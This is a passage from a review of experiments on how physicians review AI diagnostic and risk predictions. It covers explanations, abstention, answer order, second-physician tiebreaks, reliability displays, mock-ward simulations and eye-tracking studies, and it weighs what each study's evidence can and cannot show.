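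The physicians also made limited use of good advice. They put the AI's diagnosis first for at most about 42% of the photographs it had diagnosed correctly, a figure that assumes all their correct answers were for those photographs. They were more willing to include its diagnosis as one of three possibilities. The correct diagnosis was in their top three about 60% of the time with AI, compared with 16% without it.

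Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the physicians' task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But the measure of reliance partly reflects how much a participant knows about skin disease. Xu and colleagues called a participant "deferential" if she was right only about photographs that the AI had also diagnosed correctly. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of recognising any given disease. If the AI is wrong about two photographs, she will misdiagnose both 78% of the time, and she will then count as deferential if she gets any others right.

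The physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with a text explanation and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not significant. The experiment gives no reason to expect text to improve accuracy over the prediction alone, but it doesn't show that text reduces it.

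Text explanations may have improved the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, the match was still better with text than with the other explanations. The sample sizes implied by the reported statistics suggest that the correlation is across physicians, not cases, which would mean that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate. It would not show whether each physician knew which of her own answers to doubt, and that knowledge would be more useful at the bedside.

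### Averages that hide opposite effects

An explanation can help one clinician and hinder another. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each judged 65 images alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation showed which parts of the image resembled parts of earlier images of fetuses whose age was known.

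The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second improvement was not significant. Six clinicians became more accurate with the explanation, two by about seven days, and four became less accurate, two by more than four days.

Much of the variation seems to come from how often people followed the model. One of the clinicians who improved by seven days said the explanation had improved their trust and understanding. Their agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%. Another clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

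The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would have made them more accurate. The result therefore doesn't show that the explanation helped anyone recognise a bad estimate.

None of the factors that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, but with ten participants only a very strong pattern would have been visible. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Sonographers routinely work out a fetus's age by measuring it, not by judging its appearance, so they were skilled professionals doing an unfamiliar task, much like the primary care physicians with their photographs.

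Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, a task much closer to their own work, did gain from an explanation on average. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with a prediction alone and 82.7% with an added explanation, a significant difference (p = 0.013). Accuracy here is the average of two rates, the share of melanomas recognised and the share of harmless moles recognised. But only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 did worse and 22 did not change. A hospital that introduced this explanation because of the average gain could not be sure it would help a particular dermatologist.

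### Explanations of a predicted risk

In nearly all of these experiments, physicians make a diagnosis from an image that they can examine themselves. A predicted risk of sepsis is harder to check because the sepsis may not have developed yet.

*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested two explanation screens for this kind of prediction with 17 clinicians, six of them physicians. One screen showed a fixed summary of the most important factors, with a text on their clinical meaning. The other let clinicians query the model interactively. The clinicians judged three patients with each screen, and each time the model was right about two and wrong about one.

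Average accuracy was 72.5% with the fixed summary and 74.5% with the interactive screen, a difference of one decision out of the 51 made with each. Clinicians moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong. The largest fall, 40 points, came when the interactive screen presented a false alarm.

The screens differed more in how many clinicians resisted the wrong prediction.

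| Clinicians who resisted the wrong prediction | Fixed summary | Interactive screen |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced in intensive care | 86% | 86% |
| Less experienced | 50% | 20% |
| All | 65% | 47% |

These percentages correspond to six of the seven experienced clinicians with each screen, and to five of the ten less experienced clinicians with one screen and two with the other. Because the difference between the screens comes from only three people, it is a reason to test interactive explanations carefully on junior staff, but not a reliable estimate of the danger. Average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after clinicians saw the AI's output on the interactive screen, without a matching gain in accuracy. Clinicians may have felt that several answers from one model were independent confirmation, as with the used-car verdicts.

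Fredriksdotter and colleagues had no group that saw the prediction without an explanation, so their experiment compares two ways of explaining a risk but cannot show whether either is better than the prediction alone. The static summary was easier and quicker to use, which is a good reason to prefer it if neither explanation improves decisions.

The evidence on SHAP is also limited. Ud Din and colleagues describe an imaging study in which ten clinicians saw several explanation formats, including SHAP. The clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it had misclassified.

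### Why the results disagree

Whether explanations seem to work depends partly on what researchers measure. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. For each outcome, they took the studies that had measured it directly and counted how many found a benefit.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
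| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Explanations did best on outcomes that researchers usually measure by asking clinicians for their opinion, and worst on resistance to wrong predictions, which only six studies tested directly. Even the 68% for decisions is probably too high, because a study that compares an explained prediction with no AI can't show what the explanation added. The review gives the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a benefit, but 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the prediction and only 0.8 from the heat map.

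Studies also differ in how often the AI is wrong, which can reverse the result, as the earlier formula implies. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, the AI was wrong 30% of the time, and in those cases accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text than with heat maps. That lowers overall accuracy by 1.9 points, which a gain of 2.7 points when the AI was right would cancel out. With the same two effects, text would have looked 1.8 points better than heat maps if the AI had been right 90% of the time, and 1.8 points worse if it had been right half the time.

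*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case, because it included only correct advice, to keep the pilot study to a reasonable length. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired performance. In such a study, an explanation that makes clinicians more willing to agree can only appear beneficial, because agreeing is always correct.

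To test whether clinicians give up correct judgements, an experiment needs participants whose initial judgements are often correct. The hospital clinicians who started at 73% accuracy therefore provide a much better test than the primary care physicians who started at 11.5%.

"Expertise" therefore has to mean skill at the task, not a professional title or years of service. Experience in intensive care seemed to protect clinicians who judged the risk of sepsis. But the US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, still followed about three in ten wrong answers, whether or not the answers came with step-by-step reasoning.

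Whether a clinician can check the explanation also matters. If explanations help only when they make an answer easier to verify, a dermatologist should gain more from an explanation that cites a visible feature of a mole than from a coloured patch whose meaning she has to guess. The positive melanoma result fits this idea, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The accurate but misleading texts in *Fool Me Once?* show the idea's limits.

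In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases, contrasting examples and familiar clinical concepts support decisions better than heat maps do. The evidence for a safety benefit is weak, because the two studies that found one had only 10 and 16 participants. Both studies also asked clinicians to compare alternatives, which may itself have produced the benefit. The largest randomised comparison in the review, with 118 participants, favoured images altered to show what would have changed the model's prediction, but it tested non-experts and measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction. Among the primary care physicians, similar images had no significant advantage over the other explanations.

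The review covers only images and excludes models that predict risk from health records. The study of 17 clinicians does cover such models, but it is small, and most other studies are about diagnosis. A hospital can't assume that a result about explanations of melanoma diagnoses will hold for a list of factors behind a predicted risk of death.

Most of these experiments also used models that newer ones have since replaced. The survey by Jabbour and colleagues ran between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist. Spitzer and colleagues recruited their radiologists in late 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Today's models would probably get more of these cases right, so physicians would see fewer errors. However, the remaining errors may be harder to recognise, and physicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. Researchers cannot test either possibility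 with an AI that is wrong in about one case in four.

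## Experiments that change how the review is organised

A hospital can change how physicians review a prediction without changing the prediction or its explanation. It can decide whether the physician or the AI answers first, which predictions the physician sees, when a second physician looks at the case, and what the reviewer has to write down.

### Who answers first

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned their 153 primary care physicians to one of two procedures as well as to a type of explanation.

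| | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first | Photograph only | Photograph with the AI's diagnosis |
| AI-first | Photograph with the AI's diagnosis | Photograph only, with the AI's output hidden |

The AI-first physicians were about 23 percentage points more accurate at the first answer, because only they had seen the AI's diagnosis. By the final answer, the difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 5 points in favour of human-first to 9 in favour of AI-first (p = 0.57). The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy, but the interval is wide enough to include a difference that would matter to patients. Hiding the AI's output after the AI-first group had seen it barely changed their accuracy, presumably because they remembered it.

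The results justify a larger trial, but they fall well short of the "clear evidence" for human-first that Xu and colleagues still claim. They rely on the share of "deferential" physicians, who were right only where the AI was right. Among physicians who read text explanations, this share was 19 percentage points higher with AI-first. But each of the study's eight groups had about 19 physicians, so the difference is roughly four people. After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, the gap was 12 points and not significant (p = 0.150). Among physicians who saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, there was no gap.

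*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting an AI before and after answering, among 70 US physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a diagnostic partner. Physicians in the AI-second group worked through a written case with resources such as PubMed or Google and recorded their answers. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read the AI's analysis and a table comparing it with their own, and kept or changed their answers. Physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case at the start and answered after reading the AI's analysis.

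| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). One would expect this if the AI-first order made physicians follow the AI more, since the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. The trial included no planted errors, so these averages can't show which order helps physicians catch more wrong advice.

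AI-second lets a hospital see what the AI changed, an advantage that the scores don't capture. Everett and colleagues could see this because physicians had recorded their own answers first. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Under AI-first, the same harm could occur without appearing in the record. Collecting this information would take about a minute of a physician's time per case, or a minute and a half excluding the six physicians who did not follow the instructions.

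The trial also revealed a flaw in how it ran the AI-second group. The model received the physician's answers along with the case, and its own answers shifted towards them even though it had been instructed to disregard them. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of a sample of 29 AI-second cases, compared with 3% of 29 matching cases from the AI-first group. An AI that has read the physician's answer can't provide an independent second opinion, so the software should send the model only the case, store its answer, and then compare that answer with the physician's.

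Showing the AI's output early may also make physicians worse at using information that the AI lacks. The working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history and an AI's predictions. Without AI, the history brought their readings closer to a fully informed benchmark, especially in the cases where it was most valuable. When the AI's prediction appeared beside the history, this pattern reversed. That effect would be especially harmful for the man on noradrenaline, because only information from outside the model could have revealed the error.

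Agarwal and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but clinical context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both depended on the same image. Agarwal and Salz conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

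### When the AI withholds a prediction

Abstention puts part of that advice into practice. The system shows the predictions it is likely to get right and leaves the other questions to the physician. Developers usually evaluate abstention by simulation, using decisions that physicians made without AI wherever the system would abstain. This assumes that a physician who learns that the AI has abstained will decide as they would without it.

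*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases were again patients with respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The experiment had four steps.

1. Each clinician treated three patients without AI.
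2. The clinicians then learned about the AI, which gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. Those assigned to abstention had to confirm that a withheld score did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.
3. Each clinician treated six more patients, three of whom had at least one score that the researchers had marked as harmful. For these scores, 125 clinicians saw the number and 134 saw the message "the model defers to you".
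4. For every patient, the clinicians estimated the likelihood of each disease and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids.

The results below cover only the diseases for which the AI's score was harmful.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

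Withholding incorrect scores returned unnecessary treatment to its rate without AI, but did not reduce missed treatment. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 when working without AI and 42 when the system withheld its score. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be fatal.

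Showing "the model defers to you" for one disease differs from having no AI because the physician still sees the AI's scores for the other diseases. Suppose a breathless patient has both heart failure and pneumonia. The AI gives heart failure a score of 88 and COPD a score of 12, and abstains on pneumonia. The physician has a diagnosis that accounts for the breathlessness, so she may prescribe diuretics and stop looking for other causes. With no AI, she would have had to consider all three diseases on equal terms. Jabbour and colleagues suggest this explanation. They also suggest that clinicians may take a withheld score as a sign that the disease is absent, even after confirming that it doesn't mean that.

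Fatigue or haste may have caused part of the increase in missed treatments, because clinicians always treated the patients without AI first. A group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether they did. But the order of patients can't explain why the two AI groups had similar rates, and that similarity shows that abstention failed to correct the problem.

The 55% is also closer to a best case for abstention than to what a hospital should expect. Jabbour and colleagues chose which scores to withhold by comparing them with the true diagnoses, then also withheld a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. A system in a hospital can't check its scores against the true diagnosis and has to rely on signs of uncertainty, so it would probably display some confident errors and withhold more correct predictions.

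Even this favourable version helped physicians little. Seeing wrong scores lowered their accuracy by 10 points, and abstention restored only 2. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points and regained 13. Clinicians who had used decision support before regained all the accuracy they had lost, but they were also older and more likely to be physicians. The study was too small to compare these groups formally.

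One possible remedy is to ask for a decision on the withheld disease before showing the other scores. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this, but it would address the mechanism they suspect.

### A second physician when the first disagrees with the AI

In another arrangement, physicians never see the AI's output. A physician and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second physician, who also works without AI, breaks the tie.

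In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this procedure from recorded judgements. They took cases that several people had judged without AI, paired those people in every possible way, and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided. They compared these decisions with those of people who had received the AI's advice. Four of the ten datasets were medical: two of dermatologists judging skin lesions and two of endoscopists looking for bowel lesions. The others included online reviews, faked videos and predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested.

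The tiebreak procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In a dataset of dermatologists who also saw explanations, it was 3 points more accurate than AI advice with explanations. The following figures for every 100 cases come from multiplying the average rates that Berger and colleagues report.

| | Cases | Right with AI advice | Right with a tiebreak |
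|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| All disagreements | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, which meant they ignored a lot of good advice but were protected when the AI was wrong. The tiebreak made much better use of the AI's correct answers but overturned more than half of the first person's correct ones. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreak was 11.9 points less accurate than AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than one person working alone. In the terms used earlier, it raises *k* and lowers *c*. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

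In the recorded data, the second person chose correctly in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right but only 47% when it was wrong, probably because the cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. These results for *c* are worse than in the theoretical example, where a senior colleague settled three-quarters of disagreements correctly.

Accuracy depends heavily on who the tiebreaker is. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues could sort people by their accuracy without AI. When the first person was of middling skill, a tiebreaker from the top third improved accuracy by 9.7 points compared with AI advice, while one from the bottom third reduced it by 3.3. They suggest giving this role to senior staff. This would take up much of their time, because the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

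The simulation also assumes that people behave the same way inside the procedure as outside it, and a similar assumption failed for abstention. The people whose judgements Berger and colleagues used didn't know that anyone might check them. A physician who knows that a colleague will see the disputed cases may take less care, and the colleague will know that every case she receives is contested. The procedure also requires a question with two possible answers. Two physicians and an AI can name three different diagnoses, and for a predicted risk the hospital would have to decide how far apart two estimates, such as 35% and 60%, must be to count as a disagreement.

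### Telling physicians how reliable the AI is

A physician who keeps the AI's output in view could still judge it better if she knew how often the AI is right about patients like this one. The experiment that addresses this most directly, in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), recruited 272 US adults online rather than physicians. Participants used details such as age, education and occupation to guess whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Each made 40 guesses and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was right 80% of the time.

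| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only participants in the last two groups did significantly better than those without AI. Showing the AI's overall accuracy added almost nothing, perhaps because it is the same for every case and so can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt.

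Behzad and colleagues designed the study so that four of the AI's eight errors came with a low confidence or accuracy figure, which was a useful warning, and four came with a misleadingly high one. Compared with participants who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw its confidence or its accuracy for similar people followed fewer of the errors with a low figure but more of those with a high one.

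*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by several of the same researchers, presents this experiment as guidance for physicians and describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that. In those cases, seeing that accuracy made participants more likely to follow the AI than seeing only its answer did. They followed the AI slightly less often than participants who saw its confidence, but that difference was not significant.

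The closest evidence from physicians is the earlier trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in which scores rose when the screen showed traffic-light ratings and the model's benchmark accuracy. An accuracy figure for similar patients could also mislead at the bedside. If the record doesn't yet include noradrenaline, the software will compare the man with patients whose blood pressure is normal without drugs, and the model's good results for them will falsely reassure his physician.

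### Making the reviewer do more than read

Some designs try to keep physicians engaged by giving them work to do. Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, tested three screens with 47 critical-care physicians in Israel. The system predicted bacteraemia, a bloodstream infection, for three patients. One screen listed the ten measurements that most influenced the algorithm's prediction, another listed the measurements physicians normally use, and the third required physicians to type in those same measurements before they could see the prediction.

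The physicians agreed with the system about equally often whichever screen they used. With only about 16 in each group, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, all the predictions were accurate, so the experiment can't show whether typing helps physicians catch errors. There is little reason to expect it to, because a physician can copy a lactate value from one box to another without forming a view of the patient.

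A more promising design focuses the physician's review on the treatment decision itself. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, built a system that lists each treatment option with the conditions it depends on and what to do if they aren't met. For a patient with a suspected recurrence and severe lung disease, for example, radiotherapy depended on confirming the recurrence and checking that his lungs could tolerate it. In a test with 250 physicians, treatment plans were scored out of 100 on how fully they met requirements set by an expert panel. Plans made with the system scored 12.9 points higher than plans made without help, and 5.2 points higher than plans made with a search tool that used the same knowledge base.

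A list of conditions gives a reviewer specific things to check, which a list of weighted factors doesn't. Wang and colleagues measured how complete the plans were, but not whether physicians noticed when the system left out a condition or got one wrong. A well-organised list could make an omission harder to see.

Requiring physicians to write down their reasons is similarly appealing. As on a rating panel, the physician should probably write them before she sees the output, because afterwards she can repeat the AI's reasons. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, both groups had to list findings for and against each diagnosis, so the trial can't isolate the effect of this requirement. The quality of the lists was nearly the same whether physicians saw the AI's output before or after making their own assessment.

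Hospitals could also plant known errors among the real outputs, to keep reviewers alert and to measure *c* directly. If an AI is wrong in one case out of 50, a physician who reviews 100 cases a month will see about two real errors, and three planted ones would more than double her practice at catching them. Measuring *c* this way would be slow, though. If she caught 12 of her first 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a hospital would have to pool results from many physicians. The software would also have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues used planted errors to measure how much they misled physicians, but did not test whether regular exposure makes physicians more vigilant.

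### Which arrangements have the strongest evidence

The table ranks the arrangements by how well researchers have tested whether each one catches errors, not by how well each one works.

| Arrangement | Tested on physicians? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Yes, in a randomised experiment with wrong predictions | Less unnecessary treatment, but no less missed treatment |
| Human-first or AI-first | Yes, in two randomised experiments | No clear difference in overall accuracy |
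| Reliability information for each case | Yes, but only combined with other information | Higher scores |
| Second physician on disagreement | Only in simulations, partly from physicians' recorded judgements | Higher average accuracy, but more of the AI's errors accepted |
| Options with conditions to check | Yes, but not for catching errors | More complete plans |
| Typing in values first | Yes, but only with accurate predictions | No difference in agreement |
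| Required reasons and planted errors | Used in trials that did not isolate their effect on vigilance | Unknown |

Abstention comes first because the experiment on it compared randomised groups on predictions known to be harmful. The result is a reason not to rely on abstention alone. The record that human-first review creates is a stronger argument for it than accuracy is. A hospital needs that record to know when the AI is making its physicians perform worse.

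Almost all the experiments with physicians were about diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists when the physician decides. Katzburg and colleagues came closest to testing the predictions that intensive-care teams use to anticipate sepsis or death, but they showed physicians only correct predictions.

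## Simulated wards, eye tracking and interviews

Most of the experiments above record a physician's answer but not how she reached it. Two physicians can reject the same wrong prediction, one because she rechecked the blood pressure and the other because she never follows the software, and both count as correct. To study how physicians decide, researchers have watched them in simulated wards, tracked their eye movements, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them. These studies are small, and several concern treatment advice, for which there is often no agreed right answer.

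### A mock ward with an invented AI

For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues set up a mock intensive-care room in London with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians saw six patients with sepsis, and each case had four steps.

1. The physician assessed the patient, prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
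2. A screen showed the AI's recommended doses and four kinds of explanation.
3. She prescribed again and could again ask for help.
4. She said whether she would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Two of the six were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses, such as a steep increase in noradrenaline for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

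Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases in which the physician would have let the dose go ahead and asked for a senior opinion. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, physicians stopped about 63 and asked for a senior opinion on another 7. In the remaining 6 cases, the patient would have received the extreme dose without a senior opinion.

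Some of those referrals may have been unrelated to the AI, because physicians already wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw its advice. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), and the two groups stopped or referred nearly the same share of unsafe advice (94% and 91%). The juniors' result therefore depended partly on having someone to ask. Asking had no drawback in the simulation, but at night the senior colleague may be asleep or with another patient.

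Physicians who stopped the advice may still have been influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each prescription moved towards the AI's dose, on the 0-to-1 scale that Rosbach and colleagues used for pathologists, and found that this shift did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician can refuse to let the AI triple the noradrenaline but still prescribe more than she had planned, which would be anchoring. The comparison is rough, though, because a recommendation could be unsafe for one drug and reasonable for the other.

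In one of each physician's unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the physician's mind, but succeeded only about 5% of the time.

Unsafe advice was easy to catch in the mock ward because the doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the researchers had told physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. A hospital should probably expect a figure lower than 83%.

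### Where the physicians looked

The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for those 19. The main measure was the number of fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. Most of the additional fixations were on the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, but this increase was not significant.

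Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the physicians, which may be true, but the evidence is weak. An increase from 75 to 94 is about a quarter, and they acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference. They also list as a limitation that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so physicians could not have told which it was by reading them more closely.

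Physicians didn't look at the monitor or the chart more after unsafe advice, either. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the physicians didn't investigate why the advice might be wrong. They may not have needed to, since they had just examined the patient and an extreme dose is obviously wrong.

The physicians' opinions of the explanations did not match where they looked. They rated the explanations in general 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but rated one that showed the past cases with the most influence on the AI only 1.4. Yet they looked at those past cases 6.1 times as much as would be expected by chance, given their size on the screen, compared with 3.3 times for a ranked list of factors. Physicians who rated an explanation more useful did not look at it more, and this was true of all four explanations.

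This is a good reason not to rely on ratings alone, including those from the panels described earlier. Counting fixations doesn't measure usefulness either, because the past cases contained more text and so took longer to read, and people also stare at things that confuse them.

The 19 physicians whose eye movements were recorded were not typical of the whole group. Only 6 of them were senior, compared with about 15 of the 19 whose eye movements the glasses failed to record. Festor and colleagues report no evidence that the missing data caused bias, but given this difference in seniority, experienced intensivists may not look at explanations in the same way.

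### Following part of the advice

A physician can do more than accept or reject treatment advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a real model, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. The model sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements. For each group, it chooses whichever of 25 dose combinations is estimated from past records to give patients the best chance of survival.

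The participants were 18 intensive-care physicians and 6 advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. Each treated four patients from real hospital records while thinking aloud. They had no AI advice for the first patient, a recommendation without an explanation for the second, a recommendation with a SHAP chart of five factors for the third, and five treatments ranked by the model's score for the fourth. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done.

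Participants chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. But they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the recommendation alone, and said it increased their confidence more. Practice may explain part of this because everyone saw the versions in the same order.

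The SHAP chart also left out what participants wanted to know, which was why a particular group of patients should get a particular dose. It showed only why the model had placed a patient in that group. The chart had no information that could answer one participant's question about why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, would be a reason to start fluids and not vasopressors.

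From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns of use.

| Pattern | Participants | Decisions with AI | Not influenced by the AI | Changed fully to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

"Consider" means that a participant either followed the advice completely or overrode it, depending on how sure they were. Those who negotiated followed only parts of the advice. One physician gave fluids at once but delayed the recommended vasopressor for a couple of hours to see whether the patient responded. Another already agreed with the general plan and was glad to use the AI's recommended amount.

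The table shows that a simple agreement rate can be misleading. Participants chose the AI's treatment in about 30 of the 72 decisions, but changed their plan completely to match it in only 12. In many of the others, they would presumably have chosen the same treatment anyway. The rate also misses the influence of advice they partly followed.

Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance. It seems better than all-or-nothing acceptance, since a physician can keep the parts she has reason to believe. But nobody knew the right treatment for these patients, so we can't tell from the study whether participants kept the right parts. Mixing the two plans can also be worse than following either the AI's full plan or the physician's own. If the AI recommends little fluid because it also recommends a vasopressor, a physician who accepts the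 fluid recommendation but refuses the vasopressor may undertreat the patient.

The labels are also uncertain, because each person's label is based on three decisions. Experience did not seem to explain the labels, and both participants in the "trust" group were attending physicians, the most senior grade.

Eight participants expected the AI to follow treatment guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors, and some lost confidence in it when it didn't. But developers built the model to find patients who might do better with treatment that differs from the guidelines. A physician who rejects every departure from them will catch dangerous advice, but will also reject the only advice that could improve on her current practice.

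Eleven participants mentioned collecting information that the AI did not have, which is a better way to settle a disagreement. They would examine the patient, use ultrasound or raise the patient's legs to see whether more fluid was likely to help. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024) describes SepsisLab, a system built on a similar idea, which predicts sepsis and suggests which laboratory tests would reduce the uncertainty. Six clinicians tried the prototype, which is enough to find design problems but not to show that the extra tests lead to better decisions.

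### Checking a predicted risk

Since the mock-ward experiment, larger randomised trials, such as the two in Pakistan, have measured the effect of planted errors on diagnosis. Researchers have also recorded how clinicians explore a working risk model. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 people at three hospital sites in China used a system called AICare. Thirteen worked in nephrology and predicted whether dialysis patients would die within a year. Three worked in obstetrics and estimated the risk of preterm birth. The group included two nurses, two medical students and an intern.

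AICare draws the patient's risk as a curve over successive visits. Clinicians can point to any visit to see the values behind the estimate, or select a factor and overlay its history on the curve. A language model adds a short written summary. Each participant judged five past patients using AICare and five using a plain digital record.

With AICare, participants' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and they found the work less demanding. Both changes were significant. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy only for eight participants at one hospital, where it rose from 25 correct answers out of 40 (62.5%) to 29 (72.5%). The model alone was right about eight of the ten patients. The rise in accuracy could easily be chance, so confidence rose without good evidence that the judgements had improved, as it did with the interactive screen in the study of 17 clinicians.

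In screen recordings of 12 participants, senior clinicians checked more than juniors. They pointed to visits on the curve an average of 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current values 1.69 times, compared with 0.40. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification", meaning that experts test the AI's reasoning instead of accepting it.

That reading is plausible, but it compares nine seniors with only three juniors. The seniors also spent about 1.8 times as long on each case with AICare, which gave them more time to move the cursor. More importantly, the recordings don't show whether the people who checked more also caught more errors. Some of the predictions were wrong, so a larger study with the same design could answer this by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions.

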